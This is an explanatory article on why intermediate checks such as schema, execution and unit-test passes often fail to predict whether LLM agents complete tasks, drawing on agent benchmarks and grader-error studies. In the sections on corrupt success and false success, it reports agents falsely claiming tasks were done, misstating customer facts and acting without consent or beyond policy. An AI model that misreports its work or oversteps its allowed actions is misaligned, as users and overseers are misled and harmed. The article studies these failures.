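# Why intermediate checks often fail to predict whether an LLM agent completes its task

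## Agent runs and the checks applied to them

An LLM agent is a system in which a large language model (LLM), the kind of model behind chatbots, carries out a task by taking actions in a software environment and reacting to the results. People use agents to fix bugs in code, operate web browsers and handle customer-service requests. Developers who evaluate an agent want to know how often it completes such tasks, but many also check things that are easier to test along the way, such as whether the agent wrote its commands in the right format, whether its code ran, and whether each stage of the work produced the expected output. Passing or failing these checks is often weak evidence of whether the agent will complete its task, though some checks predict completion well for some tasks.

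### How an agent works

*AI Agent Systems*, a survey by Xu (2026), describes an agent as a model inside a loop. On each pass, the agent collects an observation from its environment, retrieves relevant stored information, and proposes an action. Software then validates and executes the action, which changes what the agent observes next. Anthropic's guide *Building Effective AI Agents* contrasts this with a workflow, where programmers fix the order of the steps beforehand. An agent chooses its next step based on the result of the last one, so two attempts at the same task can take different routes and both be correct.

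Most of an agent's actions are tool calls. A tool is a function that developers make available to the model, such as one that searches a database or sends an email. To call a tool, the model outputs structured text with the function's name and a value for each of its inputs (the arguments). The surrounding software then runs the function and returns the result. Developers make this possible by supplying a definition of every tool. Under the Model Context Protocol (2024), an open standard for connecting models to tools, the definition consists of a name, a plain-language description and an input schema, which is a machine-readable list of the tool's parameters.

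Environment state is the condition of everything the agent can read or change at a given moment, such as the files on a disk or the rows in a database. *τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark of simulated customer service in which a second LLM plays the customer and the state consists mainly of a company's records. Its airline section has a mock database of 500 customers, 300 flights and 2,000 reservations, and the agent has six tools that only read the database and six that write to it. Each tool call returns an observation, which may be data, a message or an error, and some calls also change the database. A trajectory is the full sequence of actions and observations in one attempt at a task.

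### A rebooking task and its checks

In an invented task of the same kind, a customer has a reservation from San Francisco to Boston on 12 June that cost her $420. She asks the airline's agent to move her to a morning flight on 14 June and refund the difference if the new flight costs less. The only morning flight that day costs $350, so the agent has to look up the booking, find the new flight, rebook her, and refund $70 to the card she paid with. The airline supplies four tools: `get_reservation`, `search_flights`, `change_flight` and `issue_refund`. None of them calculates fare differences, so the agent writes its own short tool, `fare_difference`.

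An intermediate check is any automatic test that evaluators apply to part of the trajectory, or to something the agent made along the way, before grading the final result. The simplest is a schema check, which tests whether a tool call or tool definition has the required names, fields and types. *Try, Check and Retry* (2026), which presents a method for improving tool calls, divides the check into three parts: the function must exist, the argument names must match the definition with no required one missing, and every value must have the right type. For `change_flight`, the check confirms that the airline has a tool of that name and that the call contains a reservation code, a flight number and a date, all as text, but it would still pass a call with another customer's reservation code.

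An action is executable if it runs in the current state of the environment without being rejected, which is a stricter requirement than satisfying its schema. Model Context Protocol's *Input validation errors as tool execution errors*, an amendment to the standard, describes a flight-booking tool that rejects departure dates in the past. A schema can specify a date's format but cannot express a comparison with today's date, so a correctly formatted date from last year passes the schema check and fails when the tool runs. The rebooking agent's action would also fail at this stage if it chose a flight whose last seat had just sold.

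A unit test runs one piece of code on fixed inputs and compares the output with a known answer. For the function that the agent wrote, a test could check that `fare_difference` returns 70 when given 420 and 350. Barres and colleagues used unit tests to build their benchmark's own tools. An LLM wrote the functions and the tests, and the researchers refined the code by hand until every test passed. In the rebooking task, a pass shows that the function subtracts correctly, but the agent can still call it with the wrong fare.

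Developers who divide a task into stages can also place a gate between two of them, which is an intermediate check that the agent must pass to continue. In the flight example, the surrounding software might let the agent move from searching to rebooking only if the search returned a flight on 14 June with a free seat. Im (2026), in *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree*, put gates just before an agent writes to the database. One checked for evidence that the write was justified, another sent a rejected write back to the agent for correction, and a third ended the episode and passed it to a human.

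A milestone is a predefined partial result that evaluators assume an agent must reach to complete the task. *Talk, Evaluate, Diagnose* (2026) defines milestones as "key events that must happen". In the example, one milestone could be that the customer's reservation shows a flight on 14 June. Long tasks can have many milestones. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a benchmark of extended computer work, averages about 27 checkpoints per task. It tests them all against the final state, with no fixed order, so that agents get credit for different valid routes.

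After a run ends, the outcome grader, which can be a program, a person or a model, decides whether it succeeded. For the rebooking task, the grader could be a program that compares the airline's database with a copy containing the right answer, in which the reservation is on the morning flight, $70 has gone back to the original card, and every other record is unchanged. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* stresses that the outcome is different from the agent's own account of it. An agent may tell the customer that her flight is booked, but the outcome is whether the reservation exists in the database. Barres and colleagues list other criteria that a task's designer can use instead of the database comparison or alongside it, including whether the agent communicated the required information and whether the trajectory contains the expected actions. End-to-end success means that the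 outcome grader decides the final result meets the task's goal, although people can disagree about what the goal includes.

### Why evaluators check the steps

Developers use intermediate checks partly because they take less work to set up than outcome checks. Anthropic describes code-based graders as fast, cheap, reproducible and easy to debug. A schema check needs only the tool's definition, and one validator works for every task that uses the tool, whereas the database comparison requires someone to work out the correct final state for each task. Intermediate checks also give results early. In the loop Xu describes, validation comes before execution, so software can stop a malformed `issue_refund` call before any money moves.

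Intermediate checks also help to locate faults, which a success rate alone cannot do. *How do I evaluate agentic workflows?* (hamel.dev) recommends that developers first measure end-to-end success, treating the agent as a black box, and examine individual steps once they know which workflows fail most. It suggests a table in which each row stands for the last step that worked and each column for the first step that failed. In one example, an agent that queries databases failed 12 times between writing a query and executing it, but only twice between choosing a tool and the planning step that followed.

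The last reason applies to tasks so hard that almost no run succeeds. *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench* (2026) tests agents on long command-line tasks and awards credit for subtasks. Although 62.8% of all runs made partial progress, ten of the models solved no tasks under strict pass-or-fail grading, so only subtask scores could distinguish those ten. One of them, Kimi K2.6, completed no tasks even when the threshold for success dropped to 95% of the available credit, but it had five near-misses and earned a quarter of the credit on average.

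Most of these uses do not require a check to predict whether the agent completes its task. A schema check that catches a malformed refund is useful whether or not the customer ends up on the right flight. Prediction matters when evaluators use a check in place of the outcome to rank models, to decide which runs to abandon, or as evidence that an agent works.

### From check to outcome

Using a check in this way assumes both that passing the checks makes end-to-end success likely and that failing one makes end-to-end failure likely. Neither assumption implies the other. For example, an agent that never finds a customer's booking is very unlikely to rebook her, but finding the booking is easy and leaves nearly all the work to do, so it doesn't make success likely.

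There is reason to doubt the first premise. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) calls valid format "a floor rather than a ceiling" for tool calls. If the rebooking agent picks the evening flight on 14 June by mistake, its calls still fit their schemas and run without error, the run passes the search gate, and the reservation reaches its milestone, but the customer has the wrong flight. According to hamel.dev, the same result can occur when a call is valid but the user never approved the action.

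The second premise is open to doubt because agents can respond to a failure, and because a check may require something that the task does not. The amendment to the Model Context Protocol is meant to show the model the tool's error message, so that a model that has sent a past date can correct it and continue. *DynSTEER* (2026) criticises evaluators who compare every trajectory with a single reference path, since many tasks have several valid solutions and the comparison penalises all but one. For example, if the airline's rules allowed it, the agent could cancel the old reservation and make a new one. A check that required a call to `change_flight` would record a failure even though the customer would still fly on the right morning.

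How far either premise holds is a question of counting. A model's output varies from run to run, so evaluators repeat tasks and sort the runs by check result and by outcome. Suppose they run the rebooking task 100 times, and count a run as passing if every tool call in it met its schema at the first attempt. These counts are invented:

| | Run succeeded | Run failed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every call passed the schema check | 36 | 44 | 80 |
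| At least one call failed it | 4 | 16 | 20 |
| Total | 40 | 60 | 100 |

The base rate is the share of all runs that succeed, here 40%. The positive predictive value is the share of passing runs that succeed, here 36 out of 80, or 45%. Learning that a run passed therefore raises the estimate of its success by only five percentage points, and the run is still more likely to fail than to succeed. The bottom row is more informative. Of the 20 runs with a failed call, 16 failed, or 80%, compared with 60% of all runs. The other four are cases of recovery, which means end-to-end success after at least one failed intermediate check.

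A check's positive predictive value is hard to interpret without the base rate of success. If a stronger model completed the task in 95% of runs, a coin toss used as a check would have a positive predictive value of about 95%, because runs that came up heads would succeed about as often as the rest. If a model succeeded in only 2% of runs, a check that picked out runs with four times that success rate would be informative, but 92% of the runs that passed it would still fail.

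The positive predictive value also depends on the share of runs that pass. It cannot exceed the base rate divided by the pass rate, because the passing runs cannot contain more successes than there are in total. In the table that ceiling is 40% divided by 80%, or 50%. If 98 of the 100 runs had passed, it would have been just under 41%, however well designed the check was. Passing a check that almost every run passes can therefore barely raise the odds of success, although the rare failure may still be a strong warning. Measures such as correlation reduce the table to one number and can hide which of the two premises accounts for the result.

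All of this assumes that the success label is right. If the answer key names the wrong flight, an agent that books the correct one passes every check but is still marked as failed, and the checks look less informative than they are. Princeton HAL's *τ-bench (airline, original)*, a leaderboard page for the predecessor of τ²-bench, lists known problems in 24 of the 50 airline tasks, including incorrect answer keys and contradictions in the airline's policy. Sierra, the company behind the series, included corrections to the airline, retail and telecom tasks in its 2026 release, *𝜏³-Bench*. Anthropic reports that its model Claude Opus 4.5 first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, which tests whether agents can reproduce published research. The model scored 95% after researchers fixed faults in the grading and the tasks and ran it in a less restrictive setup.

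Even when a grader has no bugs, a run's label may depend on the grading method. Im scored 2,160 airline and retail runs twice, once by comparing the final database with the answer key and once by having an LLM judge read the transcript. The two verdicts agreed on only 56.2% of runs, although the judge was consistent, repeating its own verdict 98.2% of the time. Im attributes the disagreement to the different evidence used, which is the conversation for the judge and the final state for the database comparison. Switching methods would move a large share of the runs between the table's two columns and could change an evaluator's conclusion about the same check.

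## What counts as success

A check can predict one kind of success well and another badly, so evaluators have to define success before they test whether a check predicts it. Four definitions are easy to confuse. The first is that the agent reaches the goal state, meaning the environment ends up as the task requires. The second is that the trajectory is valid, meaning the whole run follows the task's rules, dependencies and procedures. The third is that the agent says it has finished, and the fourth is that the outcome grader records a pass.

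Suppose the airline in the rebooking task has two rules for its agents: they must get the customer's agreement before changing a booking, and they must tell her only what their tools show. These runs are invented:

| What happens in the run | Goal state reached | Trajectory valid | Agent reports completion | Grader passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent rebooks the customer and refunds $70 without asking her to confirm | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
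| The last seat sells while the customer is deciding, and the agent tells her so | No | Yes | No | No |
| `issue_refund` returns an error, but the agent says the $70 is on its way | No | No | Yes | No |
| The agent finishes the work but hits its step limit before telling her | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| The agent forgets the refund and says all is done; the grader compares only the flights | No | No | Yes | Yes |
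| The agent cancels and rebooks, as the airline allows; the grader looks for the old reservation code | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

Many benchmarks report only the last column, which can make a useful check look useless. For example, a check for the customer's agreement would correctly flag the run in the top row, but evaluators who compared the flag with the grader's verdict would count it as a false alarm. A run, or its first few actions, can also be executable without being valid, since `change_flight` may run without the customer's agreement.

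### Successes that break the rules

Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026), in *Beyond Task Completion*, use the term corrupt success for a run that reaches the correct final state while violating the task's procedures. They ran GPT-5, Kimi-K2-Thinking and Mistral-Large-3 four times on each airline and retail task in τ-bench, the predecessor of τ²-Bench, and let the benchmark's own grader decide which runs succeeded. GPT-5 then read each transcript alongside the policy and the expected answer, and judged it on six conditions. The agent's actions had to comply with the policy, and its statements about the policy had to be true. Its claims about what it had done had to match its tool calls, and the data it reported had to match what the tools returned. It also had to respect the customer's stated wishes and answer the customer's questions. A success counted only if it met all six:

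| | Retail, all successes | Retail, no violation | Airline, all successes | Airline, no violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 79% | 58% | 60% | 44% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 61% | 27% | 48% | 30% |
| Mistral-Large-3 | 68% | 16% | 40% | 9% |

Depending on the model and domain, 27% to 78% of the successes were corrupt. In retail, Mistral scored higher than Kimi on the benchmark's own measure but lower once violations counted. GPT-5 was also less consistent by the stricter standard. It succeeded in all four attempts on 58% of the retail tasks, but all four attempts were free of violations on only 24%.

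In one airline run, a customer falsely claimed to be a Gold member. GPT-5 looked up her profile, which listed a regular membership, but still described her as a Gold member in its note transferring her to a human agent. The run passed because the grader checked only that GPT-5 had looked up the profile and left the database unchanged. In another run, Kimi made the flight change that the answer key required but told the customer that an 11 pm departure left at 5 pm.

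Because an LLM judge had identified the violations, the researchers read all 131 airline runs it had flagged as corrupt successes. They confirmed about 94% to 95% of these flags for each model, so false alarms explain little of the airline result. They did not do the same for the successes the judge had cleared, which leaves open how many violations it missed.

The rate of corrupt success depends heavily on which rules are counted. *Policy-Verified Self-Training* (2026) checked successful airline runs on τ²-Bench against policy rules written as code, and found violations in only 1 of 152 successes in one set of runs and 10 of 189 in another. A forbidden change to the database usually makes the final state wrong too, so the outcome grader has already failed most of the runs that such rules would catch. Cao and colleagues also counted false statements, which don't change the database. This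 probably explains much of the difference between the two papers' rates, although the models and the benchmark version also differed. Even with coded rules, the rate on airline tasks can be higher. *Policy-Verified Self-Training* also cites runs by another model, Gemma 4 26B, in which 17 of 98 successes broke a coded rule.

The gap between outcome and validity can also widen as tasks get harder. *BABA-Bench* (2026) tests agents that act as advocates for patients, and grades both the results and the procedure. Agents achieved every required outcome in 921 of 1,974 runs, but broke at least one procedural rule in 254 of those. The share of completed runs that broke a rule was 11% in the easiest setting, 24% in the middle one and 45% in the hardest. Claude Opus 5 completed the most cases, but 36% of its completed runs broke a rule, compared with 14% for GPT-5.6 Terra.

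### Agents that wrongly report success

An agent's own report is the easiest success signal to collect because it needs no grader. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) studies how often that report is wrong. It defines a false success as a run in which the agent claims to have completed a task but the environment's state shows otherwise. This is the reverse of a corrupt success, in which the final state is right but the agent reached it improperly.

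The study used 9,876 runs by eight families of models from the public τ²-Bench leaderboard, of which 1,730 had failed. Advani sorted the failures by matching phrases in the agent's closing message. A failure counted as a false success if the message had wording such as "successfully", as an honest failure if it had wording such as "unable", and as ambiguous if it had both or neither. Human labels agreed with this method on 91.5% of a sample of 200.

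False successes made up 45% to 48% of failures in the airline and retail domains, but only 3% in telecom. In telecom, the simulated customer can independently check the state of the environment, which may discourage false claims or expose them before the conversation ends. Advani treats this as a hypothesis, because τ²-Bench has only one such domain and it produced 15 false successes. The share of failures that were false successes also varied by model, from 13% for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking-Preview.

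These figures are shares of failures, not of all completion claims. The dataset contains 8,146 successes and 616 false successes. If every successful run also ended with a claim of completion, about 93% of the claims were true, compared with an overall success rate of 82% (own calculation, leaving out the ambiguous runs). A claim of completion was therefore some evidence of success, but someone who relied on it would have missed more than a third of the failures.

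Advani then tested whether software could separate false successes from real ones, using AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). AUROC is the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen false success a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen real one, so guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1. Five LLM judges, each tried with five prompts, reached 0.64 at best, and giving them the full task specification did not raise the best score. Simple classifiers based on the words and word pairs in the text reached about 0.83 on tasks not in their training data.

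The judges appeared to take confident language as evidence of completion. They rated runs that ended by claiming success as more complete than runs that ended by admitting failure, whatever had happened. The classifiers were trained on labelled outcomes, so they could learn which wording went with failure. When each method flagged the most suspicious 10% of runs, a classifier caught 72% of the false successes and the best judge caught 13%, although half of the classifier's flags were false alarms. Much of the classifier's performance was specific to the domain. Classifiers trained on airline runs and tested on retail runs, or the reverse, scored only 0.66 to 0.70.

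### How often graders are wrong

A run counted as a false success may have actually succeeded, because the grader that failed it can be wrong. People who review graded runs regularly find mistakes. *AgentRewardBench* (Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues, 2025) had experts label 1,302 runs by four models on five benchmarks of web tasks. When the benchmarks' rule-based graders passed a run, the experts agreed 83.8% of the time. However, the graders passed only 55.9% of the runs the experts considered successful. One task asked for the national park closest to the largest city in Maine. The grader required the exact text "Acadia National Park" and would fail an agent that gave the same answer in a full sentence.

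These errors changed which model looked better. On the WebArena benchmark, the rule-based graders gave Qwen2.5-VL a higher success rate than GPT-4o (29.5% versus 25.6%), but the experts gave GPT-4o the higher rate (42.3% versus 33.3%). Expert labels are not perfect either, as two experts who labelled the same subset of runs agreed on success in 89.3% of cases.

Gan, He and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Web Agent Evaluation on WebArena-Lite*, found the same kind of error with a newer model. They ran GPT-5.5 on all 165 tasks of a reduced version of WebArena, in four settings with different step limits and guidance, and reviewed every run that the automatic grader had failed. The grader had missed 47 successes, and counting them raised the success rate by 5.45 to 8.49 percentage points, depending on the setting. If the grader's passes were all correct, it had failed about a fifth of the real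 successes (own calculation). The reviewers did not look for wrong passes, so their corrections could only raise the scores. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026), an audit of five computer-use benchmarks, also concentrated on failures. It judged 15.3% of the fail verdicts it examined to be wrong, including 4.7% where the task itself was broken.

Graders also pass runs that they should fail. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) compared 496 official labels from tool-calling benchmarks with expert judgements and found 92 disagreements. In one wrong pass, a customer asked to return two orders, and the agent transferred the customer to a human without returning either. Cao and colleagues describe a run that passed by accident. GPT-5 correctly refused to cancel or change a ticket and offered the customer a new booking instead. The program playing the customer accepted but ended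 the conversation in the same message, so the agent never made the booking. The run passed because the answer key expected an unchanged database, and it would have failed if the agent had made the legitimate booking.

LLM judges tend to pass runs that failed. *Let's Think in Two Steps* (Andrade, Cha and colleagues, 2025) tested models that judge agents partly from images, across web, desktop and robotics tasks, and found that some detected only about half of the failures. In Im's airline and retail runs, the judge passed 92% of the runs that failed the database comparison. Two people labelled 120 of the runs and identified 11 in which the agent had made a change the task did not call for, such as cancelling a reservation when the policy did not allow it. The judge passed all 11. A judge built on a stronger model passed six, and when Im gave it the policy document, it caught all 11 but also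 failed most of the correct runs. A rule that used no model also caught all 11 by comparing only whether the task called for a database change with whether one had occurred.

### What grader error does to a check

A simple formula shows how far errors in the success label can hide a check's value. Suppose the grader wrongly passes a share *a* of true failures and wrongly fails a share *b* of true successes, and that these shares are the same whether or not a run passed the check. In a group of runs with a true success rate *p*, the grader correctly records a success for a share *p*(1 − *b*) of the runs and mistakenly records one for a share (1 − *p*)*a*. The measured success rate is therefore:

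*p*(1 − *b*) + (1 − *p*)*a* = *a* + *p*(1 − *a* − *b*)

Now let *p*₁ be the true success rate of runs that passed the check and *p*₀ that of runs that failed it. Subtracting one measured rate from the other cancels the lone *a*:

measured gap = (*p*₁ − *p*₀)(1 − *a* − *b*)

In the earlier invented set of 100 rebooking runs, 36 of the 80 runs that passed the schema check succeeded (45%), as did 4 of the 20 that failed it (20%), a true gap of 25 percentage points. Suppose a grader gets a quarter of the successes and a quarter of the failures wrong. Among the 80 runs that passed the check, it marks 27 of the 36 successes and 11 of the 44 failures as successful, for a measured success rate of 47.5%. Among the other 20, it marks 3 of the 4 successes and 4 of the 16 failures as successful, for a rate of 35%. The measured gap is 12.5 points, half the true gap, as the formula predicts. However, the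 positive predictive value rises slightly, from 45% to 47.5%, so an evaluator who looked only at that number would not notice a problem.

The error rates published by Im and by Lù and colleagues allow a rough estimate of the factor for real graders (own calculations):

| Grader | *a* | *b* | 1 − *a* − *b* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Database comparison, airline and retail | 0.16 | 0.20 | 0.64 |
| LLM judge, airline and retail | 0.92 | 0.03 | 0.04 |
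| Rule-based graders, web tasks | 0.04 | 0.44 | 0.52 |
| GPT-4o judge, web tasks | 0.13 | 0.17 | 0.70 |

With Im's judge as the grader, a check with a true gap of 25 points would show a gap of about one point, and almost any check would look useless. The LLM judge preserved more of the gap than the rules did on web tasks but far less on customer service, so evaluators can't assume that one type of grader is always better. To estimate the true gap, they can have people label a sample of runs, estimate *a* and *b*, and divide the measured gap by the factor. But when the factor is close to zero, the division magnifies random measurement error so much that the estimate is unreliable.

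The formula fails if the check and the grader tend to make the same mistakes, because shared errors can make the check look better than it is. Suppose a check requires a call to `change_flight` and the grader looks for the old reservation code. Both would reject an agent that cancelled and rebooked, so the check would appear to predict failure even though the customer got her flight. This can also happen when an LLM judges the final target, as in the Tool-Genesis benchmark, if the same features of a run affect both the check and the judge.

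The error rates can also differ between agents. *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (2026) reanalysed the expert-labelled web runs and found that evaluators accepted failed runs more often when they came from stronger agents. The difference between an evaluator's rate of correct passes and its rate of wrong passes, which equals 1 − *a* − *b*, tended to be smaller for stronger agents, with an average correlation of −0.76. The data covers only four agents, so the size of the effect is uncertain. If the effect holds more widely, a check could seem to lose predictive power as models improve when only the grader's accuracy has fallen.

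### Whether to grade the procedure

Evaluators disagree about whether a run that reaches the goal by breaking rules should count as a success. The best reason for grading only the outcome is that procedural checks can penalise valid routes that their designers did not foresee. Google's *The Anatomy of Harness Engineering* therefore advises developers not to enforce a rigid sequence of tools on complex tasks.

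Some procedural rules also matter very little. *Willful Disobedience* (2026) looked for violations in τ²-Bench runs with perfect outcome scores. Of the 723 violations it counted in runs by Claude, 449 were cases of Claude writing to the customer and calling a tool in the same message. More important rules can be hard to judge. Im's two annotators initially agreed in 84% of runs on whether the agent had handled the task correctly, but in only 65% on whether it had complied with the policy. After they met to align their criteria, they agreed on policy compliance in 74% of runs. When people disagree this often about a label, a check's failure to predict it may be weak evidence against the check.

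Unexpected routes can still cause problems when only the outcome is graded, because someone has to specify the right outcome. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 4.5 found a loophole in the policy for a τ²-Bench flight booking and got the customer a better result, but failed the task as written.

The best reason to grade procedure as well is that some harm does not show up in the state the grader inspects. The false claim of Gold membership could have led a human agent to give the customer compensation she was not entitled to, yet the database matched the answer key. Of the 254 rule-breaking successes in *BABA-Bench*, 164 lacked a necessary permission, which a grader cannot detect by looking only at the result. The result may not show the order of steps either. *PolicyGuide* (2026), which presents a system for guiding agents through a policy, checked telecom runs for steps such as obtaining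 consent and diagnosing a fault before trying to fix it. A plain agent got both the outcome and the procedure right in 17.5% of 160 runs, compared with 56.2% for an agent using the system.

The two arguments apply to different rules. Evaluators can require the agent to obtain the customer's consent without requiring it to call `change_flight`, because consent protects her whichever route the agent takes, and the tool call is only one route. They can also judge the outcome and the process separately, as *CXBench* (2026) does for customer service in regulated industries, where a run needs both a correct outcome and a compliant process to count as an overall success. Separate labels are more useful than a combined one for testing an intermediate check. A check for consent will help predict any label that requires consent, almost by definition, but that would not show that it predicts whether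 the customer ends up on the right flight.

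## What a passed schema or execution check establishes

Treating a passed check as a sign of success assumes that runs that pass it are likely to succeed. A check is necessary for success if every successful run passes it, and sufficient if every run that passes it succeeds. Schema and execution checks are often close to necessary but rarely close to sufficient. The agent in the rebooking task cannot put the customer on a new flight without sending at least one well-formed call that changes a booking, but it can send such a call and still choose the wrong flight. A check for at least one valid call may therefore be necessary, but a check that every call is valid at the first attempt is not, because an agent can correct a rejected call.

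Every successful run passes a strictly necessary check, so the share of passing runs that succeed (the check's positive predictive value) equals the overall success rate divided by the pass rate. This is the highest value possible for those two rates.

*OpenHarmony Bench* (2026), a benchmark from Huawei, Beihang University and Fudan University, tests coding agents on adding features to mobile apps and fixing bugs in them. A task counts as complete only if the app passes a build check, meaning that it compiles into a program a device can install, and then behaves correctly in tests. Eight models each attempted 153 tasks three times, with up to five rounds of repairs when an app did not compile. The final apps passed the build check in 94.8% to 100% of attempts, depending on the model, but the models completed only 48.4% to 58.4% of the tasks.

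All of DeepSeek-V4-Pro's apps built successfully, but the model completed 52.1% of its tasks, so a successful build did not help predict whether an attempt had worked. The build check was most informative for MiniMax-M3, where a pass raised the estimated chance of success from 48.4% to 51.0% (own calculation). For every model, a failed final build ruled out success.

### What each check guarantees

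Sigdel and Baral (2026), in *Schema First Tool APIs for LLM Agents*, use the term semantic misuse for a call that fits its schema but does not suit the task. Code that an agent writes can likewise pass its checks and still be wrong for the task:

| What passed | What the pass guarantees | What can still be wrong in the rebooking task |
|---|---|---|
| A well-formed call | The tool exists, and the arguments have the required names and types | The reservation code belongs to another customer |
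| An accepted call | The tool's own conditions held at that moment, and it returned no error | The agent changed the flight before the customer agreed, or the change never reached the database |
| A program that runs | The lines that ran on this input raised no error | `fare_difference` returns the wrong number, or has a fault in a line that did not run |
| A unit test | The output matched the expected answer for the inputs tested | The function fails on other inputs, or the agent gives it the wrong fare |

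A passed schema or execution check covers a single call or piece of code. Completing the task also depends on whether the agent acted on the right booking, did what the customer meant, took the steps in the right order and had the intended effect on the airline's records.

Singh, Uniyal and colleagues (2026), in *EmailBench*, measured both valid execution and success for the same agents. They gave eight model configurations 206 office tasks in a simulated mailbox, with tools for messages, calendars, contacts and to-do lists. These are the results for four of them:

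| Model | Calls without an error | Runs with calls and no errors | Tasks passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 99.7% | 94.7% | 33.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 99.7% | 96.6% | 29.6% |
| GPT-5.5 with reasoning | 94.1% | 88.3% | 27.7% |
| GPT-5 | 92.1% | 57.8% | 20.9% |

At most 35% of Claude Sonnet 4.5's 195 error-free runs succeeded, since it had only 69 passes in total (own calculation). GPT-5 had a much lower share of error-free runs, mainly because it failed 71 tasks without calling any tool. A check on tool calls cannot assess such runs, so an agent can have a high rate of valid calls even if it makes no calls on many tasks.

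The benchmark itself accounts for some of the failures. The agents lacked the tools for some tasks, and the researchers did not compare their LLM judge with human experts. However, removing 54 tasks with known access problems did not narrow the gap, as pass rates on the remaining 152 were even lower, at 18% to 28%.

### Valid calls with the wrong meaning

A meaning gap exists when a valid call is not the one the task requires. Suppose the customer also has a return reservation from Boston to San Francisco, and the agent passes that reservation's code to `change_flight` by mistake. The tool accepts the code because it has the right format and belongs to a real booking. A test that checks only the call cannot detect the mistake, because detecting it requires comparing the call with the customer's request.

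An agent can also make the correct call without the evidence to justify it. Lin, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *From Evidence to Action*, describe an agent that must refund a duplicate charge. Reading that charge C1 was for $49.99 does not establish the amount of charge C2, even if the two amounts match. Their evaluator records which tool result each fact came from and fails a run if the agent acts before obtaining the required facts about the right object.

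One study tested ten combinations of a model and the software that runs it on 131 tasks that each called for a single action. In 37% to 67% of the runs where the agent acted, it did so before it had all the required evidence. When the agent gathered the evidence first, it succeeded in 93% to 100% of runs for nine of the combinations and 83% for the tenth. The difference is partly due to the scoring, which counts a run as a failure if the agent acts too early. The high success rates still show that these agents seldom got the tool, the target or the amount wrong once they had looked up the facts.

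In a further experiment, Lin and colleagues hid a decisive record in 43 of these tasks. Three of the combinations still acted in 47% to 53% of the runs they completed. Hiding the record did not change the tools or their schemas, so a schema check could still pass these calls.

### Faults that the check never reaches

A check has a coverage gap when it never runs the faulty part. Suppose `fare_difference` has a separate branch for bookings with several passengers, and that branch doesn't multiply the difference by the number of passengers. A unit test that uses one passenger's fares would still pass. If the customer were travelling with her daughter, the function would calculate half the refund she was due.

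*SYSMOBENCH* (Cheng, Tang and colleagues, 2025) reports the same problem in formal models of software written by LLMs. A formal model is a mathematical description of the states a system can be in and the actions that move it between them. A program called a model checker explores those states by executing the actions. A model can pass this runtime check even if some of its actions contain errors, provided the checker never executes those actions.

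This can happen because each action can run only when a certain condition holds. The benchmark includes a spinlock, which lets only one thread of a program use a resource at a time. A thread can release the lock only if it holds it. If a mistake in the model prevented every thread from acquiring the lock, the checker would never execute the release action and could not find an error in it.

The benchmark's results show that a runtime pass can cover little of a model's behavior. Claude Sonnet 4 wrote a model of Etcd Raft, a system that keeps copies of data consistent across several computers. The model's syntax was fully correct and it ran without errors, but the checker executed only 25% of its actions. In a comparison with logs from the real system, only 7.7% of the system's actions matched the model. An agent produced a second version by translating the code statement by statement. The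 checker executed 66.7% of that version's actions, and 15.4% of the system's actions matched it.

That second version also satisfied 92.3% of the invariants, which are rules that should hold in every state the model can reach. A model can satisfy most invariants and still match the real system poorly, because a rule may hold only because the model never reaches a state that would break it. On the much simpler spinlock, all the models passed the syntax and runtime checks with every action executed, and 80% to 100% of the system's actions matched. A runtime pass is therefore easier to interpret if the evaluator also reports how much of the model ran.

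Checks on a whole task can also miss unfinished work. In one run from Singh and colleagues, the agent had to create three folders and sort an inbox into them in a set order. The run passed all six programmed checks, which did not cover the whole workflow. However, the agent created a second set of the folders, kept listing messages and reached its step limit before finishing. The run was graded a failure only because an LLM judge also assessed whether the work was complete.

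### Accepted actions without the intended effect

An effect gap exists when a tool accepts a call but the intended change does not occur. For example, `change_flight` might queue the change and reply that it has received the request, but a fault later discards the change. The call is valid and the reply contains no error, but the customer is still on her old flight.

An execution check can also fail when the action succeeded. Suppose `issue_refund` pays the $70 but the network loses the reply, so the agent sees only a timeout. It would see the same timeout if the refund had never gone through, so it cannot tell from the timeout whether calling the tool again would pay the customer twice or stopping would leave her unpaid.

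Wang (2026), in *Callability Is Not Operability*, uses the term "operational ambiguity" for cases where two histories look identical to the agent but no next action is safe in both. A more capable model may guess better, but it cannot guarantee the right choice from the same information. The tool's designers can solve the problem by letting the agent look up what happened, or by making the same action safe in either case. For example, they can give each refund an identifier so that a repeated request pays only once.

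Wang calls a tool callable if an agent can find it, send it a valid call and exchange valid messages with it. A tool is operable if its interface also gives the agent what it needs to continue safely when something goes wrong. The experiments compared interfaces using Qwen 3.7 Plus, DeepSeek V4 Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol. Each comparison held the task, the starting data, the injected fault and the model fixed, and changed only the interface. These are the pooled results for the three models:

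| Feature of the interface | Injected fault | Effect of the feature, in percentage points | 95% confidence interval for its size |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent can resume an interrupted call | Temporary interruption | 100 more recoveries | 100 to 100 |
| The system saves the state of the call | Loss of the running program's memory | 100 more recoveries | 100 to 100 |
| The tool prevents repeated effects | Reply lost after the action took effect | 56.9 fewer duplicate effects | 37.5 to 76.4 |
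| The tool rechecks its conditions before writing | Data or permissions changed after the agent looked | 50.0 fewer unsafe changes | 30.6 to 68.1 |
| The agent can verify the resulting state | False report of success or failure | 27.8 fewer incorrect final claims | 18.1 to 37.5 |

The verification result comes from 144 matched pairs of runs, and each of the other results comes from 72. In the lost-reply tests, the agent's original call was valid and took effect under both interfaces, so a schema check on that call would have passed under both, although the rate of duplicate effects differed by 57 points. Wang repeated the safety tests with a persistent database. The weaker interfaces produced nine duplicate effects and three unsafe changes, and the stronger ones produced none.

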